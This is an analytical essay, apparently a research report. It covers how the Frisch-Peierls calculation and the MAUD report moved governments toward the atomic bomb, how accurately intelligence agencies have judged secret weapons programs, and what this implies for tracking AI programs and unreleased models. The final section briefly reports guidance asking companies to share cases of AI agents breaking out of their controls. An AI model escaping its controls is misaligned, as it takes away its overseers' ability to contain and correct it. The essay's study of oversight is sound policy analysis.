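By early 1940 Frisch was in Birmingham, where Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, worked. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into his formulas because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Bohr had meanwhile argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The common form, uranium-238, absorbs so many neutrons that even a large block of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235.

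Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, gave the answer in March. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. In a larger one, more of them split a nucleus and release new neutrons. At the critical radius the gains equal the losses. To find it, Frisch and Peierls first worked out how far a neutron travels on average before it causes a fission:

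λ = 1 / (nσ)

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimeter and σ is the cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. They assumed nearly every collision causes fission and took σ as 10⁻²³ square centimeters. For metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, n is about 3.8 × 10²², so λ is 2.6 centimeters. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, the critical radius was 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimeters. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

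Frisch and Peierls also had to show that the metal would explode before it flew apart. If slow neutrons carry the reaction, the number of neutrons takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The uranium would expand and stop the reaction within about the same time, so the bomb would be little better than ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, the same growth takes only 4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. One neutron would multiply to as many neutrons as there are nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 in roughly a fifth of a microsecond, compared with roughly 6 thousandths of a second for slow neutrons. They estimated that a 5-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

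*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their critical mass was far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound. The modern figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. It's easy to see how a good method gave such a bad number. The critical radius is proportional to 1/(ρσ), where ρ is the density, so the critical mass is proportional to

1 / (ρ²σ³)

If the true cross-section were a third of the assumed one, the critical mass would be 27 times as large, or about 16 kilograms. If it were a tenth, the critical mass would be 600 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls could therefore be badly wrong about the cross-section and still be right that an aircraft could carry the uranium.

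Einstein's letter had described a bomb carried into a port by ship, because it might prove too heavy for an aircraft. A weapon that size would have been of limited military interest. Once it seemed that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than tons of uranium, governments had less reason to doubt that it could be a practical weapon. They now had to ask how much it would cost to separate that amount and whether Germany would do it first. Frisch and Peierls thought 100,000 tubes, each hot on one side and cold on the other, could produce 100 grams a day. The British later dropped that method.

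In a second, non-technical paper, Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not know whether anyone in Germany had had the same idea. They suggested finding out about German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the separation method they favored. They also asked for strict secrecy, since even a rumor linking uranium separation to a bomb might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". They thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, but the American plants turned out to be enormous.

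### From a memorandum to a plan

A committee of British physicists started work on the question within weeks. Ptak (2008), a dealer in historical science books, dates its first meeting to 10 April 1940. The committee took its codename, MAUD, from a telegram in which Bohr mentioned "Maud Ray Kent". His British colleagues suspected the phrase was a coded message about atomic research, but Maud Ray was his children's former governess, who lived in Kent.

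The physicists compared ways of separating uranium and ran experiments. They also asked engineers and industrial firms how long the work would take and what it would cost, which the American committee had barely begun to do. In its July 1941 report, the MAUD Committee (1941) said it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced as the work went on. It now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that an existing bomber could carry it. It estimated that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

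The committee could not test the main principle on a small scale, because a lump below the critical mass will not explode. Its members had to base their recommendation to build a factory on theory and measurements. They made it because they thought any remaining error was unlikely to change the conclusion. Frisch and Peierls had the same margin for error.

| Source | Uranium-235 | Cost | First bomb |
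|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical mass of 0.6 kg | "Not prohibitive" | Separation in several months at best |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Bomb of 11 kg | £5 million for a plant, about $20 million | End of 1943 |
| American academy review, November 1941 | Critical mass of 2 to 100 kg | $50 million to $100 million for separation | Later than the British thought |
| What happened | Critical mass of about 50 kg, bare | $2.2 billion for the whole project | July 1945 |

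### How the British findings reached Roosevelt

The Americans had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, but its findings did not reach everyone who needed them. Briggs received British papers and kept them in his safe without showing them to his own committee. The Nuclear Museum dates this to around March 1941 and describes the papers as the MAUD Committee's report, but that report was not finished until July, so they were more likely earlier findings. In August Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham professor to whom Frisch and Peierls had given their memorandum, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and was dismayed to learn what Briggs had done. Holden (2018) describes how Oliphant then went to Berkeley to see the physicist Ernest Lawrence, whom he already knew.

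This account probably overstates Oliphant's influence. Lawrence had been pressing for faster work since early 1941. His complaints reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new science organization and had taken over the Uranium Committee in June 1940. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific society, for a review. Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist, delivered it on 17 May. His committee expected no bomb before 1945 and considered only a slow-neutron design, fourteen months after Frisch and Peierls had explained why slow neutrons would not work. A second report in July was no more encouraging. Days later, and before Oliphant arrived, Bush received a draft of the MAUD report through his London office.

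Bush met with Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president said he could find the money and told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and to ask the army about construction, but not to start production without permission. Compton's third review, on 6 November, supported the British conclusion, and the National Academy of Sciences (1941) warned that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

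How much this review added depends partly on whether it was independent of the British report, and accounts differ. Smyth, who joined the Uranium Committee's successor that summer, writes that Compton's group did not see the report. *The British Mission*, an account of the British scientists in the American project, states that the group received copies. Even if Smyth is right, the review was not fully independent, because Bush already knew the British answer and, by Gosling's account, wanted the review partly to check it.

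Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep it in his own safe. By March he wanted the project "pushed", with due regard to time. In May the scientists could not decide which of four methods of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all of them. The army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August to build the plants and put Leslie Groves in charge on 17 September. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and about $500 million, more than 1,600 times what the government had approved by November 1941.

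### Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

Germany recognized the military possibility first. Two Hamburg scientists wrote to the war ministry about nuclear explosives in April 1939, and the army was organizing research by the time war began in September. But in early 1942 army officials concluded that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war, and gave up most of their control of the project. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and other scientists, and afterwards supported a modest reactor program rather than a crash program for a bomb.

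According to a note in *The Manhattan Project*, the German effort had foundered by the middle of 1942 without leaving the laboratory stage, but American investigators learned this only late in the war. Roosevelt approved the $500 million about six months after that effort failed, when the Americans still believed they were racing Germany.

German officials were also right about the date. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. The British report that persuaded Washington gave a date about a year and a half too early, while the May 1941 review that had disappointed Bush gave the correct one.

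The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* printed their finding in 1940, as Ptak notes. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that spring.

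Flerov's inference from the silence was good because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before. The silence also had an innocent explanation, since many physicists had moved to radar and other war work. Smyth writes that this soon left the censorship committee with almost nothing to examine. But Flerov was right, and by keeping individual results out of print, the Americans had helped to reveal that the project existed.

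He was probably not the first to warn Moscow. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* traces the earliest Soviet intelligence on the bomb to internal British discussions of the MAUD report in the second half of 1941. On 28 September 1942, the State Defense Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, ordered scientists to resume work on uranium and report the next spring on whether a bomb was possible. The order came about a year after the first spy reports, while German troops were in Stalingrad. The Soviet Union did not begin an all-out program until after Hiroshima.

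Japan also researched an atomic bomb. By the end of the war it had built several cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments, but Gosling reports that growing shortages kept the bomb research from being a high priority.

### How long it took

Gosling writes that "No single decision" created the American project, so the lag depends on which date counts as commitment. The table gives the number of months from five starting points to three possible commitment dates, ignoring the day of the month.

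| Starting point | Faster research, October 1941 | Roosevelt's "OK", January 1942 | Full funding, December 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 34 | 37 | 48 |
| First notice to the navy, March 1939 | 31 | 34 | 45 |
| First notice to Roosevelt, October 1939 | 24 | 27 | 38 |
| Frisch-Peierls calculation, March 1940 | 19 | 22 | 33 |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | 3 | 6 | 17 |

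January 1942 is the best date for a decision in principle, because by then the project had the president's support, an organization and the prospect of money. December 1942 is the best date for a full commitment. That was four years after the discovery of fission, but the navy had learned of its military potential only three months after the discovery, and the president after ten.

In 1939, governments learned only that a bomb was conceivable. Once someone in authority had a credible plan with a weight, a price and a date, Washington took three months to speed up the research and another fourteen months to work through the alternatives and decide what to build.

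### Why it took so long

The four years divide into three fairly clear stages. For the first fifteen months, nobody had done the calculation that made a portable bomb look possible. The MAUD Committee then spent sixteen months turning that calculation into a plan, and American decisions and engineering took up the remaining seventeen. Scientific doubt explains most of the first stage and a good part of the second. The doubt was sincere, and even Szilard and Fermi, who badly wanted the work to go ahead, shared it.

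Some of the doubt arose because most physicists who thought about explosions in 1939 pictured natural uranium or slow neutrons. They rightly concluded that neither would make a good bomb, but they had not seriously considered nearly pure uranium-235. After March 1940, most of the errors made a bomb seem easier to build than it was. The British put the plant's cost at around a hundredth of what the Americans eventually spent on their whole project, which must have made the proposal easier to accept. A more accurate report might have persuaded Roosevelt to wait until after the war, as the Germans did.

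Briggs's committee lost time. It had little money, rarely met and drew up no plan for a weapon. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) blamed the administrators' attitude to scientists and repeated reorganizations, which he thought had lost the country its early lead. He was an aggrieved participant, and he wrongly presumed that others had caught up, when the German project had already failed. But the slow-neutron report of May 1941 supports his complaint, because it shows that the official reviewers did not yet understand the most important argument for a bomb.

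Secrecy between allies did less harm than one might expect, because the British shared their findings. The delay was on the American side, where Briggs, a cautious man, received the findings and did not circulate them. If he had passed on the British papers in March 1941, Bush might have learned four months earlier what he read in July. Measured from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the loss could be closer to a year, since the Americans had many more physicists and far more money than the British but began serious planning only after the British had finished theirs. American security rules probably made this worse. In 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the Uranium Committee, which kept out Szilard, Fermi, Wigner and Teller, though the committee still consulted some of them.

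The war led some governments to act faster on fission and held back others. The imminent fall of France helped Bush get his science organization approved in a meeting of less than ten minutes. Pearl Harbor led to an almost unlimited budget, but Roosevelt had sped up the research two months earlier. Britain had the best plan in 1941 but lacked the resources to carry it out while fighting for survival. Germany could not build a bomb in the time the war allowed.

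### What could happen again

The decisive step combined two published results, Peierls's theory and Bohr's argument, with Frisch's question about pure uranium-235. Capabilities of other technologies can go unnoticed in the same way, as some abilities of language models did until somebody thought of step-by-step prompting. Officials would miss such a capability if they tracked only secret work, or if they found an early warning vague and had nobody whose job was to turn it into an estimate of cost and time.

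A single official can also hold up any warning that arrives as a confidential technical report. Roosevelt's government got around Briggs because Bush had a second source in London and physicists such as Lawrence and Oliphant complained widely. A government that hears about AI from only one company contact or testing institute is vulnerable to the same kind of delay.

Fission differed from AI in having a critical mass, a physical threshold below which a bomb does not explode. One calculation could show that this mass was small enough for an aircraft to carry. No comparable number marks the start of an AI takeoff, so a government can argue for years about whether AI research is accelerating.

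The physicists also wanted governments to know. They telephoned the navy and recruited Einstein, and they needed public money because no company would build separation plants for a weapon it could not sell. Scientists who need a government's money will tell it about their work sooner or later. An AI company has its own data centers and paying customers, so it can make a lot of progress without asking the government for anything, and it may prefer that the government not take an interest.

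The clue Flerov noticed, a halt in publication, would also be weaker for AI. Nuclear physicists had published nearly everything until 1940, so their silence stood out. Leading AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so their silence about one more would be easy to overlook.

Time may be the most important difference. Even with an interested president and a world war under way, the United States took seventeen months after the MAUD report to reach full funding. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress takes about as long to reach the tenfold pace. The Manhattan Project could tolerate the delay because the competitor it feared had already given up.

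## How well intelligence agencies have estimated secret weapons programs

Any government that tries to follow a foreign AI program will have to estimate how far a rival has got with something it is hiding. Intelligence agencies have done this for nuclear weapons since the 1940s, when officers misjudged the German bomb project and the United States raced against it for more than two years after it had stalled. Scholars have since checked many of the old estimates against what happened. They disagree about how good the estimates were, partly because they counted different things.

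### Counting hits and misses

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, was an early version of a study he later published with Adam Mount. It covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It sorts American intelligence on each state into overestimates, underestimates and correct estimates, then tests whether policy, culture, organizations or institutions explain the mistakes. Overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and the main causes were related to policy. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the 2010 count was nine overestimates in 16 countries, among them Libya, Iran and North Korea.

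Montgomery used "policy" to mean that an existing attitude towards a country distorts what analysts conclude about it. His example was North Korea. In the 1990s, while the United States and North Korea had some diplomatic contact, American analysts worried about a few plutonium bombs. As relations worsened in the early 2000s, they also warned of a program to enrich uranium, which Montgomery thought dubious. But the influence can also run the other way, since alarming intelligence is a good reason to adopt a harsher policy. Later evidence also weakened his example. In November 2010, a few months after Montgomery presented these results, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The plant may have been newer than the 2002 warnings implied, so the analysts may have been wrong about the date, but they were right that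 North Korea wanted to enrich uranium.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority in 2018, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and found that the American and British ones were right well over 90% of the time, while the continental agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

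These results can both be true. If an agency made 20 assessments of each of 16 countries and got one badly wrong for each of nine countries, it would have misjudged more than half the countries, yet 311 of its 320 assessments, or 97%, would be correct. Montgomery also chose countries already suspected of wanting a bomb, where false alarms are most likely, while a count of assessments includes many quiet years in which analysts correctly expected nothing to happen. The choice of unit doesn't explain everything, because the two scholars also disagree about which way the errors usually go. Part of that disagreement probably comes from how they interpreted vague estimates.

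Miller (2021) studied a narrower question, whether American estimates between 1957 and 1966 correctly judged other countries' intentions to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80% did. The average hides a large change, and the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives enough detail to see how large:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
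| Predictions that a country would seek weapons, and how many came true | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Score for predicting "no" every time | 58% | 64% |

The last row follows from Miller's counts. In the late 1950s, the analysts did worse than they would have by always answering no. They were also far too confident, since only six of the 14 judgments they expressed as certainties turned out to be true, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

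Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early mistakes, and he checks several other explanations. The first reconnaissance satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. About a fifth of all assessments used words like "could" or "might" and were impossible to score, but that share was, if anything, higher in the 1950s, so the estimates did not get vaguer. The learning explanation is plausible, though it rests largely on ruling out the other explanations. The 199 assessments also cover the same few dozen countries repeatedly, so they amount to much less than 199 independent tests.

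### Nine famous cases

| Case | Estimate | Truth | What settled it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942–44 | Perhaps level with the Allies or ahead | Never left the laboratory | Captured papers, late 1944 | Pace, too fast |
| Soviet bomb, 1948–49 | Most probably mid-1953 | Tested 29 August 1949 | Fallout collected by an aircraft | Pace, too slow |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Well over a hundred by mid-1961 | A handful | Satellite photographs | Pace, too fast |
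| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Some illegal work suspected | Tens of thousands of staff | A defector in 1989 | Existence of most of the program |
| Iraqi bomb, November 1990 | Unlikely before the late 1990s | Large hidden program | Defectors and inspectors after the 1991 war | Existence |
| Iraqi weapons, October 2002 | Active nuclear program, chemical and biological weapons | No nuclear program and no substantial stocks | Searches after the 2003 invasion | Existence, imagined |
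| Indian nuclear tests, May 1998 | No test expected | Five tests in three days | India announced them | Intentions |
| Syrian reactor, 2001–07 | Missed during early construction | Nearly finished when Israel bombed it | Photographs from inside, 2007 | Existence |
| North Korean enrichment, 2002–10 | A plant perhaps running by mid-decade | A plant running by 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | Pace, still disputed |

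Analysts sometimes made large errors for reasons other than poor information. In the missile case, British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started from different assumptions. They came closer to the truth on long-range missiles but did badly on shorter-range ones.

American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late, and CIA analysts repeated the wrong date even after the test. A 1948 American paper, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, stated that the project's exact status was impossible to determine. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" for a bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the National Security Archive, an American weather aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September collected radioactive debris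 that revealed the test. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts still produced a paper repeating the mid-1953 date three days before President Truman announced the test. They had little contact with the people doing scientific intelligence. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their office had cut itself off from almost the whole defense and foreign policy establishment.

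The error was almost four years, measured from the most probable date. The CIA's director said afterwards that it was only "a few months", measuring from the earliest possible date.

The German case is sometimes called a success. War on the Rocks, reviewing Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*, stresses that American intelligence eventually concluded, rightly, that Germany was far behind. It did so very late, when the Manhattan Project was close to its goal. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the contrast with the Soviet case to General Groves's central control over intelligence on Germany, which nobody had for the Soviet Union. That may be part of the explanation, but Allied armies were also advancing into Germany, followed closely by scientists who could read the documents and question the physicists. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union,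 however well the agencies were organized.

### Existence, pace and intentions

An agency can miss a program altogether. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) lists the early construction of Syria's reactor among the American agencies' failures. The agencies also largely missed the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. American officials had grounds for suspicion, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's institutes, revealed its scale when he defected to Britain in 1989. Satellite photographs had been of little use to analysts because a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

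The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that the CIA similarly missed Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, and that other countries' agencies did worse.

Agencies that knew a program existed have still misjudged its pace, as they did with the German, Soviet and North Korean bombs and with Soviet missiles. They have both overestimated and underestimated it. These errors are the easiest to correct, because a test, a photograph or a captured document shows how far the program had progressed by a given date.

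Intentions are harder to estimate than capabilities, and sometimes there is no intention to find because the government has not made up its mind. India had shown in 1974 that it could explode a nuclear device. American analysts did not foresee that a new government would decide to do it again, although the ruling party had promised in its election platform to bring nuclear weapons into the armed forces. The New York Sun's *In Search of Real Time Answers* describes American intelligence as "caught completely off guard".

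Estimates of a country's intentions can also change much more sharply than estimates of its capability. In 2005 the American agencies judged that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons, but in 2007 they judged that it had stopped work on them in 2003. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008), their estimate of Iran's capability hardly changed.

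Bollfrass's study of India and Argentina, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, quotes a 1969 report in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's first test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally true, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly surprised. Later in 1969 the committee said it could give six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one, but conceded that India could prepare a demonstration in secret. It came much closer in December 1973, when it noted that India might develop explosives for peaceful purposes and that this would mean it could make weapons. When India carried out its test, it called it a peaceful explosion.

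### Judging others by oneself

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will reason and act as the analyst would. An inquiry into the Indian tests, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, blamed a belief among American analysts and officials that India's new leaders would weigh the consequences of testing as Washington did. Sherman Kent, who oversaw American national estimates, faced the same charge because his office judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In an essay published by the CIA, Kent defended the reasoning by arguing that the Soviet decision was a blunder. He had a point, since the missiles did turn out badly for Khrushchev, but a forecast that allows only for sensible behavior will miss a rival's blunders.

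Analysts tend to judge a rival's technical progress by their own country's difficulties. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, at the end of the Second World War Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought it never would. Both men knew what the Manhattan Project had demanded of American industry, and both thought poorly of Soviet industry. Neither gave enough weight to how much easier a bomb is to build once others have shown that it works, or to what spies had already taken from the Manhattan Project.

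### Correcting the last mistake

Intelligence agencies tend to look harder for what they have just missed. In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. The *Case Study* in the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report on the Iraq intelligence failure describes their surprise after the war at learning that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had successfully hidden them. This "humbling discovery", in the commission's words, influenced estimates for the next twelve years.

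In 1997 US intelligence agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear program. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but six years had passed since the Gulf War and they could not rule it out. By October 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade.

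The commission concluded that almost all of the 2002 judgments were wrong. Its account of the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying shows how the reasoning went wrong. Most agencies decided the tubes were for centrifuges because they could be used that way and Iraq was good at hiding things. But the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, so no answer from Iraq could have counted against their theory.

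The evidence on biological weapons was no better. It came almost entirely from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. Serious doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations, but nobody told Powell. The commission also criticized the president's daily intelligence summary, because repeated reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

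Lord Butler's British inquiry found in 2004 that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced assessments in London too. Laurence Silberman, co-chairman of the American commission, told reporters that the agencies had worked from assumptions "based on what they had seen in 1991", according to the Sun Journal.

Scholars have since studied overcorrection directly. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, assesses a study by Cullen Nutt of how one failure influences the next judgment. The Syrian case may be an example of correction in the other direction, toward caution. In 2008 American officials expressed high confidence that the bombed building had been a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Memories of Iraq may have made them timid, but a careful reading of the evidence would also have led to the same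 conclusion, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

Analysts can also lean towards overestimates deliberately. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of American analysis of the Soviet Union, reports that analysts of Soviet forces sometimes hedged towards the worst plausible case, on the theory that an underestimate could mean defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. This theory overlooks the Soviet Union's response to American spending. If each side arms against the worst case, both build more weapons, and the threat each faces moves closer to that case.

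Political pressure is another possible explanation for the errors, and the commission and Montgomery disagree about it. The commission found no evidence of pressure, and the analysts all told it they had never skewed a judgment for political reasons. But people seldom admit to doing that and may not notice when they do. The commission also had no mandate to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. Its finding makes crude interference unlikely but does not rule out the subtler influence that Montgomery had in mind.

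### When finding nothing means something

In 1990, analysts had little direct evidence of an active Iraqi nuclear program and took that as a sign that Iraq was far from a bomb. Evidence was similarly scarce in 2002, but this time they inferred that Iraq was hiding a program.

Finding no sign of a weapons program, like seeing no leaks from a company, means little if the program would probably have stayed hidden anyway. In 1990 the chance of detection was small, because Iraq concealed its work well and the Americans were not looking in the right places, so finding nothing should have left them uncertain. The chance was still small in October 2002, because the United States had no embassy in Baghdad and international inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. The Americans should again have stayed uncertain, starting from Iraq's bad record. But finding nothing cannot be evidence of a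 program unless a country hiding one would leave fewer traces than an innocent country. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. An active program would then have been much harder to hide, so each empty site should have counted as stronger evidence against one than it did.

The commission blamed analysts for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had, but not for suspecting Iraq, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to give up weapons. Training may help correct the analysts' failing. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found that they were prone to the same biases about uncertainty as the general public and that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. It is unclear whether the improvement would last under deadlines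 at work.

### Failures are famous

Legislatures hold inquiries into disasters but not into years when the estimates were accurate, so the nine cases above are good evidence of how agencies fail but poor evidence of how often. American agencies have done little to measure how often they are wrong, since as recently as the early 2010s they had no systematic way of scoring their own forecasts.

Some accurate warnings also look wrong later because governments acted on them. Sokolski's project, which examined eight cases with former officials, found that in the 1970s the White House quickly pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop when it saw signs that they were working towards a bomb. Neither built one, so a warning that South Korea was heading for nuclear weapons now looks like an overestimate in a tally of forecasts.

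American intelligence also understood Pakistan's nuclear progress well, but policymakers made little use of that knowledge because other goals mattered more to them. Sokolski concludes that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely why governments failed to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. His witnesses had worked in intelligence and policy, and some may have preferred that conclusion, but the Pakistani and Israeli cases support it.

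### What carries over to AI

The agencies' record on nuclear programs overstates how well they would estimate secret AI programs. Uranium mines, reactors and enrichment plants are large and use unusual materials, and a test explosion reveals a program's success even if the country wants to hide it. In September 1949, CIA analysts were wrong by four years about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but fallout collected by a weather aircraft revealed the error within weeks. A working AI model gives off no comparable physical signal, so an agency could keep a wrong estimate of a secret model until the developer released it, somebody talked, or the system caused an accident.

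Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI. The equipment has innocent uses, the buildings look ordinary, and the decisive evidence came from a person. The chips and power supplies used for AI are easier to monitor, but they indicate the size of an effort better than its results. People may matter more as sources. Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who tracked the German bomb project, remarked that "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare". AI researchers, by contrast, change employers, publish and gossip, though a government could restrict this.

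Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs and for those that relied on imports, even though imports should be easy to trace. Both findings look discouraging for AI, and the second applies well to a Chinese AI company that depends on foreign chips, some of them smuggled. He also found that stricter international inspections, which have no equivalent for AI, improved estimates even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites.

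The most important difference is that an AI takeoff could leave less margin for error. American estimates of the 1960s normally looked ten years ahead, and an error of two or three years usually left time to respond. If a takeoff lasted 18 months, the same error would be longer than the takeoff itself. Developers' intentions would also matter more, because they could switch chips from serving customers to research without building new facilities.

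The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek is the nearest thing to a test. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history at the time. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's estimate that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips. Many concluded that advanced AI might no longer need huge spending on hardware.

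DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had shown a preview of the reasoning model in November and published V3, with the cost figure, in December. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 the previous September, so DeepSeek was about four months behind on that kind of model. The surprise came from an assumption that chip export restrictions had left Chinese developers much further behind, much like the earlier assumption about Soviet industry. Investors then overcorrected. The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, and Nvidia's sales kept growing.

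The misjudgment of DeepSeek was mainly a failure of investors, journalists and politicians. The American intelligence agencies' expectations are not public, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. Two official assessments came later. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee reported that DeepSeek was believed to use tens of thousands of chips covered by American export restrictions. The company's figure of 2,048 chips was for one training run, so the two figures are compatible, but the committee's suggests a much larger operation. In September the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

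An American agency comparing American products with Chinese ones has an obvious interest in the result. But other testers can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the work, which nobody could do with an estimate of a Soviet missile force. The assessment covers only what DeepSeek chose to release, and it came eight months after the surprise even though the company publishes its models on the internet.

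## What governments are told about unreleased models

A government can ask a company on its own soil about its unreleased models, but the company may not have to answer. In early December 2026, no American federal law required developers to report models they used only internally. California required a confidential summary every three months, New York was about to do the same, and the European Union required a detailed report only when a model went on the market.

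### The order of 2 June 2026

The main federal arrangement comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

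The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners. If a company uses a model internally for six months before that release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and gives officials the full 30 days, the government's awareness still lags by about five months. *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies pushed for 14. A 90-day period would have cut the lag in this example to three months. If the company never releases the model, the 30 days never begin. It could tell officials earlier, but it is not required to.

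The designation also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. Such a model is unlikely while both skills depend so heavily on programming. Even so, officials who test a model for hacking won't learn how much of a company's research it does.

News reports have called the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself, which the White House has declined to publish. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no change, and said that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI chose to disclose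 that it had submitted Astra, but when a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it declined or took part.

Federal guidance of 16 October, also voluntary, comes closer to covering internal models. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it is aimed especially at "high-risk, non-public systems" and asks companies to share cases in which AI agents broke out of their controls, as well as near-misses. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

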